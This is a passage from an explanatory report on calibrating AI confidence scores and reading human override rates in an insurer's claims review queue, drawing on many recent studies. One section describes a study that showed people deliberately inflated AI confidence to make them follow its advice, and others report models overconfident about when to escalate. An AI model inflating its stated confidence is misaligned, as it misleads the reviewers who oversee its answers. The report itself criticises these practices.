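Isotonic regression assumes no formula relating scores to accuracy. The insurer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and records the share of right answers at each. Wherever a higher score has a lower share than the one before it, the insurer merges the two and gives both their combined share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as the scores rise. The result is a step function that converts each old score into a new one.

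Applied to system A, with the right answers known for the whole month, the three methods give these scores:

| Original score | Actually right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 88% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 0.85 | 85% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.65 | 65% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Temperature scaling fits a T of about 1.15, because one value has to serve the whole range and the other 80,000 claims needed no correction. This lowers the problem claims from 0.95 to 0.93, still above the threshold, so the software keeps accepting them. Platt scaling does no better here, because its added constant is almost exactly zero. Isotonic regression lowers the claims to 0.88, and they go to review. Temperature and Platt scaling work well when overconfidence follows a smooth pattern across the range, but they can't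 correct errors confined to one part of it, and such errors matter most in the marginal band.

Because isotonic regression is so flexible, it needs enough checked claims at every score level, or it will fit chance variation. It can also merge groups the insurer wants to keep apart. If a sample showed 89% right at 0.85 and 88% at 0.95, both would get the same new score and no threshold could separate them.

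Isotonic regression can greatly reduce ECE. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it cut the ECE of four language models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. The original scores evidently contained useful information on the wrong scale. An insurer should measure its own gain on claims that it didn't use for the fitting, because the fitted step function always looks well calibrated on the data used to fit it.

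### Calibration within groups

Scores can match the error rate overall and still be wrong for every kind of case. Suppose the 20,000 claims scored at 0.95 consist of 12,000 with typed invoices, which the AI gets wrong 1% of the time, and 8,000 with handwritten ones, which it gets wrong 11% of the time. The total is 1,000 errors, the 5% that the score implies. But at the insurer's prices, an 11% error rate makes every handwritten claim worth reviewing, and reviewing them all would gain the insurer about $17,000 a month.

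*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports differences of this size in the calibration of fine-tuned language models across fields. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.043 in psychology to 0.189 in management. Right answers had higher average confidence than wrong ones in all 24 combinations of model and field, so the scores were somewhat informative in every field. But the same confidence threshold would have corresponded to a different error rate in each field.

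The direct remedy is to recalibrate each group separately. Multicalibration goes further and requires the scores to match the error rates in many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as handwritten invoices and claims from new customers. One algorithm for it divides the score range into bins, finds any group whose average score in a bin differs too much from its actual results, corrects that group's scores, and repeats until no such group remains. Each group needs its own checked cases, so if 400 claims near the threshold are enough for one group, ten separate groups need 4,000. It seems sensible to start with a few groups whose differences plausibly affect the AI's accuracy and that have many claims near the threshold.

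### Where a language model's score comes from

A conventional classifier produces a probability for each possible answer. A language model that reads an invoice and writes "€420" has no single number of this kind, so somebody has to choose how to get one. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods and sorts them into three families:

| Source of the score | How it works | Main difficulty |
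|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combine the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of text (tokens) in its answer | Needs access to these probabilities, and they depend on the surrounding text |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | Answers cluster on a few values, often too high |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and take the share of answers that match | Costs several runs, and a model can repeat the same mistake |

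The Google DeepMind fact-checker in the previous section used agreement among up to 50 runs. It is hard to say whether that is generally the best choice because comparisons disagree, partly due to how researchers take the measurements.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that an answer's token probability depends heavily on the text before it. They took five open models and four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the preceding text when measuring token probability. Token probability ranked answers poorly after a bare question, with an average AUROC of 0.568, but reached 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, so it looked better than token probability in one comparison and worse in the other. The average token score for the same answers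 also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold of 0.5 set under one prompt would make no sense under the other.

These models answered without long reasoning. Token probability is harder to interpret in models that reason before they answer, because they resolve much of their uncertainty while reasoning and then write the conclusion with near certainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares token probability with stated confidence in four reasoning models. Stated confidence ranked answers better in four of seven comparisons, whereas token probability was consistently better in the study's non-reasoning models.

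Agreement between samples has mixed results too. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With a moderate number of samples, agreement ranked answers less well than stated confidence did. Combining both signals with just two samples raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average, and beat either signal alone even when that signal used many more samples. The gains were largest in mathematics, where these models get much of their training, so an insurer may not see the same improvement on invoices.

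Agreement looks somewhat better calibrated. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) tested GPT-4o on three sets of claims. On the hardest set, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.40, token probability 0.41 and a consistency score 0.27. The consistency score measured whether the model's judgments were logically consistent with each other, which is related to repeated sampling but not the same. Even an ECE of 0.27 is far too large for a cost rule that depends on differences of a few percentage points.

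Stated confidence also limits where a threshold can be set, because models tend to name the same few numbers, such as 0.90 and 0.95. In the mathematics tests of *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), three models that stated their confidence had between 15 and 22 usable thresholds. A version with a trained readout, which produces a continuous score, had 372. On programming tasks, one model gave its highest confidence value to half of its answers, so no threshold could automatically accept fewer than half.

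Training can improve all three types of score together. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained to state its confidence more accurately. The training also improved a score based on agreement, whose ECE fell from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. Even after training, the error on unfamiliar questions was slightly larger than the error on familiar ones had been before it. An insurer that buys such a model still has to test it on its own claims.

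### One threshold, eight routing rates

A public-sector experiment shows how a confidence score that depends on details of the set-up can affect a review queue. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight versions of the task, which differed in such things as whether the prompt included examples and whether the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy, measured as agreement with human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

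Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to human review. The rule flagged 0.9% of answers in one version and 41.0% in another. A department with 100,000 cases would have 900 reviews with the first version and 41,000 with the second, with no real change in the quality of the AI's answers.

In the version with step-by-step reasoning, the confidence score did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, at least partly because of how the software extracted it. The software took the highest probability of any valid topic code at one selected position in the output. This worked tolerably in the default version, where the rule flagged 36.0% of answers and 83.6% of the rest were right, compared with 69.6% of all answers. With step-by-step reasoning, the selected position could come before the final answer, so the score may have measured something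 other than confidence in that answer. Nearly all the scores were close to 1, and the rule flagged only 0.9% of answers. Of the rest, 68.7% were right, compared with 68.5% of all answers.

This shows that a change of prompt can disable a review rule without affecting accuracy, though Yorke is clear that it doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident in general. A team that monitors only accuracy would miss the problem. A change this large would show up in the routing rate within a day, but detecting a smaller one would require a new reliability diagram, so it's worth drawing one after every change of model, prompt or extraction code.

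The experiment also suggests a limit to using agreement as a confidence score. All eight versions assigned the same topic to 908 questions, but the human coders had assigned a different one to 191 of these, about a fifth. Some of the disagreements may be the coders' mistakes, since a question about a women's refuge can reasonably count as crime or as social welfare. But eight versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than unanimity among eight independent people.

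### Letting the model decide when to escalate

Some AI agents have no explicit threshold and decide for themselves whether to act or ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this arrangement on eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks came from records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task used dilemmas about self-driving cars.

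In each trial, the model saw a case, usually with a hint such as the share of similar loan applications that lenders had approved. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the hint's reliability to plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They took the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold.

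| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A value above 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means that the model escalated more than half of its decisions even when the hint was very reliable. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, were 38 points apart. All the models tested escalated often on the driving dilemmas, from 68% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B to 98% for Mistral Small 24B with a hint, which seems reasonable for questions without an agreed answer.

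The researchers also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This assumes that a model acts on its own uncertainty as it would on a stated percentage, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Under that assumption, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. An organisation that checked only GPT-5-mini's average would have missed large errors. The model's inferred estimate averaged 80%, against an actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments.

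DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to bring the models into line with the 75% threshold that suits a 4-to-1 ratio of error cost to escalation cost. They counted how often a model made the cheaper choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved little when it was told the costs unless it was also allowed to reason about them. Doing both produced a large improvement, but the figures are rough because the reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition.

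Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost of an error and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which it had not been trained on. Without the hint, it used a made-up accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the calculation correctly. At the 4-to-1 cost ratio, its choices were then right only 48% to 68% of the time.

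So the training taught the model to apply the cost rule but did not solve the harder problem of making its estimate of its own accuracy trustworthy. This is a reason for the insurer to keep comparing the score with the threshold in ordinary software, which does it without error and needs no training. The effort can then go into improving the score.

### The score that reviewers see

The software uses the score to decide where a claim goes, and many systems also show it to the reviewer. The score used for routing has to match the error rate because the software compares it with a threshold based on costs. A displayed score works through its effect on the reviewer, who may ignore it, overreact to it or combine it badly with what she already knows. The insurer can show her the same number, a different one, or none.

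In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued for showing people a deliberately miscalibrated confidence score. They had noticed that people changed their answer only about half the time after seeing advice. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They answered first, then saw the advice with its confidence and could revise. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

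The researchers trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to adjust the displayed confidence in the way that should help them most. The adjustment never changed the recommended answer. It raised the displayed confidence and kept it above a high minimum, because hesitant advice had little effect on people. In new experiments with about 50 people per task, participants who saw the inflated confidence improved more than those who saw the original. In a repeat in the UK, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities.

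This is a weak basis for inflating scores in a review queue, and Vodrahalli and colleagues say the method is not suitable for practical use and can mislead people. Their participants were not experts and were generally less accurate than the advice, so following it more often was bound to help. They also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn that the advice's confidence was exaggerated. The gains were greater on the two tasks where the advice was about 90% accurate than on the two where it was 78% accurate. The claims routed to reviewers are those with low confidence scores, and in the running example the AI is right on 77% of them. Pushing reviewers to agree more would defeat much of the purpose of sending them these claims.

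A year later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offered an explanation of why honest scores can fail people. Their argument is that a score can be calibrated on average and still mislead a sensible reviewer who has information of her own. An invented case shows how. The AI gives some claims a 70% chance of being valid and others an 80% chance, and both figures are right on average. The reviewer also forms an impression from the customer's letter:

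| AI's score for "valid" | Letter looks doubtful | Letter looks sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60% valid (half of the claims) | 80% valid (half) | 70% valid |
| 0.80 | 40% valid (a fifth of the claims) | 90% valid (four fifths) | 80% valid |

When the letter looks doubtful, a claim scored 0.80 is less likely to be valid than one scored 0.70, so the best policy would be to pay such claims at 0.70 and refuse them at 0.80. No reasonable person would do that, because it means trusting the AI less when it is more confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such cases exist even with perfectly calibrated scores, and that anyone who trusts higher scores more must then make some avoidable mistakes.

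The proposed remedy is human alignment, which means that the chance a claim is valid should never fall when both the AI's confidence and the reviewer's own confidence rise. Multicalibration achieves this by calibrating the score at each level of the reviewer's confidence, so that 80% of claims scored 0.80 are valid, both among those she doubts and among those she believes. This is more attractive than inflating the score because the score still matches the rate of valid claims.

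Later evidence that poor alignment between an AI's confidence and people's own harms decisions is stronger than the evidence that recalibrating the scores helps. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a card game with 703 participants, who guessed the colour of a hidden card after seeing part of the pile and then a perfectly calibrated AI's estimate. The researchers biased which cards people saw to control how well the AI's confidence fitted with theirs. When a participant's first guess was poor, the share who ended with the best guess was at least 15 percentage points higher in the well-aligned groups. Recalibrating the scores for the badly aligned group cut its largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 points.

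Alignment may also help people learn when to rely on the AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that with perfect alignment, a reviewer's best policy is to use one cutoff on the AI's confidence for each level of her own confidence. She then has to learn only a few cutoffs, instead of learning separately what to do for every pair of confidence levels. The supporting tests applied learning algorithms to data from two earlier studies, so they don't show that people learn faster.

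To use human alignment, the insurer would have to ask reviewers to record their own confidence before seeing the AI's, on enough claims with checked answers to recalibrate every level. That is a lot of work for a method whose measured gain was 2 points in a card game. Leaving the score off the reviewer's screen requires none of this work, and the fact-checking experiment gives some reason to do it.

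## What an override rate measures

The override rate can be used to estimate the AI's error rate without relying on confidence scores, but the estimate can be far off because it mixes the AI's mistakes with the reviewers'. In the running example, reviewers change 20.7% of the answers they see, while 23% of those answers are wrong.

### Two sources of overrides

A reviewer may override an answer because it is wrong and she catches the error, or she may change an answer that was right. Wrong answers make up a share e of the routed cases, and reviewers catch a share s of them, which contributes s × e to the override rate. Right answers make up the remaining 1 − e, and reviewers change a share f of those. Together,

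O = s × e + f × (1 − e).

For the insurer's reviewers, this gives

O = 0.80 × 0.23 + 0.03 × 0.77 = 20.7%.

In claims per month:

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 3,680 | 920 | 4,600 |
| AI right | 462 | 14,938 | 15,400 |
| Total | 4,142 | 15,858 | 20,000 |

The log contains only the bottom row. The override rate is lower than the error rate here because reviewers miss 920 errors but change only 462 correct answers. The two rates would be equal if reviewers were perfect, or if they missed as many errors as they introduced. With a false override rate of about 6%, for example, reviewers would change 920 correct answers and O would be exactly 23%, but 1,840 claims would have the wrong outcome.

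*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) gives a real case where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. An automatic classifier flagged 26.1% of a collection of add-ons for AI agents as vulnerable to attack. When checked on 200 add-ons, it detected 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. Correcting for both kinds of mistake raised the estimate only to 26.5%. But if just 5% of the add-ons had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged 9.6%, almost twice the true share. For the insurer's reviewers, the two kinds of mistake cancel when the error rate is 13%. The override rate understates the error rate above that point and overstates it below.

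The equation also gives the share of overrides that correct an error, s × e / O. In the example, this is 3,680 out of 4,142, or 89%. This share can be far lower. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined software warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Physicians overrode 78.2% of 4,120 warnings, but only 29.4% of the 289 overrides checked were judged appropriate. If those 289 were typical, physicians appropriately overrode about 23% of all warnings. Even if every warning they followed was also wrong, fewer than half of all warnings would have been wrong.

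### Two explanations for the same fall

Suppose the insurer's override rate falls from 20.7% to 13.5%. A better model would explain this, but so would less careful reviewers:

| | Before | Better model | Worse reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of routed claims (e) | 23% | 13.6% | 23% |
| Catch rate (s) | 80% | 80% | 52% |
| False override rate (f) | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Override rate (O) | 20.7% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
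| Errors missed | 920 | 544 | 2,208 |
| Right answers spoiled | 462 | 518 | 308 |
| Average gain per review, after paying $4 | $12.09 | $4.29 | $6.42 |

If the model has improved, the average review is worth much less than before, and the insurer should consider releasing some of the claims near the threshold. If the reviewers have got worse, they still save $2.10 per claim after costs, so releasing the 12,000 claims at 0.85 would lose another $25,200 a month. In that case the insurer should find out what has gone wrong with the reviewing, because bringing the reviewers back to their earlier standard would be worth $113,400 a month.

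A million reviews would measure the 13.5% more precisely, but one rate can't determine three unknowns. The same rate would fit a model that made no errors if reviewers changed 13.5% of its right answers. The equation constrains the unknowns only weakly. O is a weighted average of f and s, so it lies between them. If reviewers change fewer than 13.5% of right answers, they must therefore catch at least 13.5% of wrong ones.

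Override rates can change for reasons unrelated to the model. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying participants for accuracy made them override the AI more often, in experiments where its advice was usually wrong. Familiarity may matter too. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, says that override rates may rise for a while after a bank adopts a new scoring system, until there is enough confidence in it.

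A low override rate can also come from the way an organisation records problems. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. A second AI, which scored the conversations, noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but the check never used those notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent didn't respond or broke a fixed technical rule. A human review queue could have the same fault if its log missed corrections that reviewers made by email or in another program.

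### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If the insurer knows s and f, it can work backwards from the override rate to the error rate. Rearranging the equation gives

O = f + e × (s − f),

and therefore

e = (O − f) / (s − f).

With the insurer's figures, this is (0.207 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 23%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. A positive test corresponds to an override, the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) to s, and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) to 1 − f. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people.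 The corrected estimate is 2.4%, which would mean more than half of the positive results were false.

But that estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% range runs from below zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

The insurer would face the same difficulty. If it measured s on 100 seeded cases and f on 100 right answers, it would estimate the error rate at 23%, give or take about 4 points, even with 20,000 reviews in the log. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about 1.5 points. Almost all of the uncertainty in the smaller test comes from measuring s and f, so testing the reviewers on more cases would improve the estimate more than collecting another month of override data.

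Researchers now use the same formula when a fallible AI judge grades another AI's answers, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the measured rates can carry over from one graded model to another only if the judge behaves the same way with both. The insurer's catch rate from last year may therefore not apply to this year's model. A better model probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot. Its override rate would then fall both because it makes fewer mistakes and because reviewers catch a smaller share of them. A correction that still used the old catch rate would exaggerate the improvement.

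### When the correction fails

The correction divides by s − f, so it works only if reviewers override wrong answers at a different rate from right ones. If they override 10% of both, the override rate is 10% whatever the model's error rate, and the formula divides by zero. Overrides are nearly as uninformative when the two rates are close. If reviewers override 25% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, each one-point change in the override rate moves the estimated error rate by 10 points, compared with 1.3 points for the insurer's actual reviewers. The coffee agent's check flagged nothing, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction could recover the true defect rate from that result.

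The formula gives an impossible answer when the override rate is below f, which produces a negative error rate, or above s, which produces an error rate over 100%. This may be chance in a small sample, but in a log of 20,000 reviews it suggests that the insurer measured s or f on cases unlike those in the queue, or that the reviewers have changed since. Some analysts replace negative results with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for the prevalence of antibodies. An insurer that did this would lose a useful warning, and the resulting error rate of 0% would look like a reason to stop reviewing.

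Small mistakes in f distort the corrected error rate most where errors are rare. Suppose the insurer reviews some claims scored at 0.99, of which 1% are wrong, and uses its usual false override rate of 3%. If the real rate is 4%, the corrected error rate is 2.3%, and if the real rate is 2%, it is slightly below zero. For claims at 0.65, the same mistakes change the estimate by less than a percentage point. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a false positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for pregnancies, avoided this problem by applying the correction only to a preselected group of reports in which 78.2% were true cases. An insurer can similarly apply the correction only to its doubtful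 claims and check the high-confidence ones directly.

The correction can also fail when s and f differ between easy and hard cases, and this is harder to notice because the result looks reasonable. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of errors on simple invoices and 50% on complicated ones. If two thirds of the errors are on simple invoices, the overall catch rate is 80%. If two thirds are on complicated ones the next month, the catch rate falls to 65%, even though the reviewers work the same way as before. With the error rate still at 23%, the override rate drops to 17.3%. The correction still assumes an 80% catch rate, so it wrongly shows the error rate falling to 18.5%.

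The remedy, which Edwards and colleagues describe for medical data, is to measure the rates and apply the correction separately for each group. That requires checked cases from every group, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lacked them for one group. It used an AI judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers and corrected the results for 65,704 pairs of comments. The judge's error rates came from a set with no pairs of two human comments, and the paper calls the assumption that these rates apply to such pairs "plausible but untested".

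Confidence routing selects cases by difficulty, so a catch rate measured on easy errors is likely to be far too high for the review queue. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test questions that went to people because the AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain could have been chance. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

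### Override rates at each confidence level

A plot of the override rate in each band of confidence scores, such as LoopDesk recommends, may seem more informative than one overall rate. But the equation applies within every band. If the scores are calibrated and the insurer's reviewers behave the same way at every score, the pattern is:

| Confidence score | Error rate | Override rate | Share of overrides that correct an error |
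|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 30.0% | 93% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 14.6% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 6.9% | 58% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 3.8% | 21% |

The normal log would supply only the top two rows. The points lie on a straight line that is flatter than the line for perfect reviewers. Anyone who treated overrides as errors would think the model was underconfident at 0.65 and overconfident at 0.99, although its scores are exactly right.

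The line also never goes below 3%, the false override rate. LoopDesk suggests a tolerance of less than 0.5% for payments and refunds. If the insurer compared override rates with that limit, no band would qualify for automatic acceptance, even if the model made no mistakes.

According to LoopDesk's guide, a smooth decline in the plot is healthy, a flat plot suggests that the confidence score is uninformative, and a U-shape suggests that the model is confidently wrong about something. Each shape could also come from how reviewers behave. Reviewers who overrode a tenth of all claims at random would produce a flat plot with any model. Reviewers could produce the smooth decline without opening an invoice, by rejecting 30% of claims marked 0.65 and 15% of those marked 0.85. A U-shape could come from reviewers who distrust confident verdicts. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI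 judgments* (2025), people's judgments about whether someone was lying tended to move further from the AI's as its confidence rose. Some of that may be arithmetic, since an extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree.

A displayed score can also hide miscalibration by changing the catch rate. Take the overconfident system from the previous section, which is wrong on 12% of claims scored at 0.95. The insurer sends a sample of these claims to reviewers who can see the score. Because 0.95 looks reassuring, they check less carefully and catch only 35% of the errors. The override rate is then

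0.35 × 0.12 + 0.03 × 0.88 = 6.8%,

almost exactly what the table gives for a calibrated model. The plot looks healthy, and the insurer goes on accepting claims that are wrong more than twice as often as their scores imply.

The same behaviour can make accurate scores look wrong. Suppose 15% of the claims scored at 0.85 are wrong, but reviewers who see the score catch only 45% of the errors. The override rate falls to 9.3%, and a correction based on the usual 80% catch rate gives an error rate of 8.2%, so the model appears underconfident. Since 8.2% is just below the break-even rate of 8.4%, the insurer would stop reviewing 12,000 claims that contain 1,800 errors. If hiding the score restored the catch rate to 80%, each of those reviews would avoid $9.45 of losses.

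*Beyond Predictions* (2025) found experimentally that people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident, and less likely to follow it when the stated confidence was accurate. Reviewers may therefore be least likely to catch the errors that most need catching, which are those with misleadingly high confidence scores.

In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, clinicians overrode 99.3% of diagnoses with confidence between 70% and 79%, 48.1% of those between 80% and 89%, and 1.7% of those above 90%. (The paper gives the last count as 390 of 2,298, which would be 17%, but the reported confidence interval fits 39.) A calibrated model would be wrong in roughly 25%, 15% and 5% of these cases. Either the model was badly overconfident in the lower bands or the clinicians rejected nearly everything with a low score, and the override rates fit both explanations.

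An insurer can test the second explanation by hiding the score on a random half of its queue. If the two halves have different override rates in the same band, the display is affecting the reviewers. If the rates match, the reviewers may still be missing errors, but the displayed score probably isn't the reason.

### Kinds of override

So far every override has counted as a judgment that the AI's answer was wrong. In practice reviewers change answers for other reasons too, and not all of them bear on the threshold. The windscreen claim could have produced any of these:

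| Kind of override | Example | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected error | The AI overlooked the €40 excess in the policy | Count it towards the error rate |
| Changed policy | The insurer stopped charging the excess last week, but the AI still deducts it | Update the AI's rules |
| Information the AI lacked | The customer phoned to say that the garage had refunded part of the bill | Give the AI access to notes of phone calls |
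| Matter of taste | The reviewer rewords the AI's letter to the customer | Leave it out of the override rate |

Banks have long made similar distinctions. The FDIC distinguishes informational overrides, which are based on facts outside the scoring process; policy overrides, which follow special rules for certain applications; and intuitional overrides, which are based on a manager's judgment. US regulators replaced their wider guidance on bank models in April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), but the categories remain useful. Comparing a bank's override rate with an insurer's needs more care, because the FDIC divides the number of overrides by all applicants. By that definition, the insurer's rate would be 4.1% instead of 20.7%.

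When a policy changes, the AI makes real errors under the new rules, but raising the threshold is a poor way to catch them. The AI may be very confident about a rule that no longer applies, so many affected claims will score 0.99 and go through without review. A cluster of overrides with the same cause is a reason to correct the rule for all claims, whatever their scores.

Reviewers may also override an answer because the AI lacked information, even though it may have answered correctly from what it had. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied workers who decided which calls about possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. A software fault caused some risk scores to use wrong figures for a family's past contact with the child welfare system. The workers could see the correct records and were free to contradict the scores, which reduced the harm. Their overrides were valuable,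 but they pointed to a broken data feed, and a confidence score calculated from the same wrong figures might not have fallen.

Edits made as a matter of taste can distort the estimates even if they are harmless. Suppose the insurer's reviewers reword the AI's letter in 5% of the claims they would otherwise have accepted, and the software logs each edit as an override. The override rate rises from 20.7% to 24.7%. A correction that ignores this estimates the error rate at 28% instead of 23%, although no payment has changed.

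Asking reviewers to choose a reason for each override helps to separate these cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions, shows that an override isn't always a correction. In 61% of the overrides, the prescriber kept the prescription but accepted the warning's advice, promising to monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. In another 16%, the prescriber's reason was that the patient had already tolerated the combination, information the software may not have had.

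A reason code doesn't guarantee that an override was sound. Reviewers in the same study judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate. The codes can also be uninformative, since prescribers chose "other" for 98 overrides but wrote an explanation for only 18. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the correction rate, because a high rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. The insurer could sort a few hundred overrides by hand to see how many concern the amount paid, since only those belong in an error rate that the cost rule multiplies by $100.

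## How the review queue changes the reviewers

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the insurer's reviewers have a fixed catch rate of 80%. Real catch rates depend on the queue. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and when they have already reviewed many cases, are in a hurry or trust the AI. Moving the threshold changes how rare the errors are and how many cases people review, so it can also change the catch rate.

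### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms and hazards on the road.

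The extra misses may occur because people get worse at telling targets from everything else (lower sensitivity) or because they demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). For the insurer, lower sensitivity would mean that reviewers confuse right and wrong answers more often. A stricter criterion would make them override less often, so both the catch rate and the false override rate would fall.

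*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's criterion became much stricter when targets were rare, with no detectable effect on sensitivity. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller than the reported average, because small studies found the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis.

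A stricter criterion can be sensible when errors are rare, because an answer that looks suspicious is then more likely to be right. If missing an error and changing a right answer to a wrong one each cost $100, the standard statistical model implies that the insurer's reviewers should catch about 82% of errors when 23% of answers are wrong, but only about 76% when 14% are wrong. The shift does harm if it goes further than this, or if a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary correction, as in cancer screening.

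It is less certain how strongly the effect applies to insurance claims, because most of the low-prevalence experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of searches, and errors are more common than that in the insurer's queue. Feedback also matters, as Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after every search whether they were right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, rarity made people more conservative only if they received feedback. Without it, they shifted slightly in the opposite direction, possibly by chance.

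The effect may be weaker for claims reviewers, because they seldom find out whether they were right about a particular claim. But it also occurs in tasks other than searching pictures for objects. In *You shall not pass*, people checking photo IDs were more likely to miss a mismatched face when mismatches were rare, and that task is closer to comparing an invoice with a policy.

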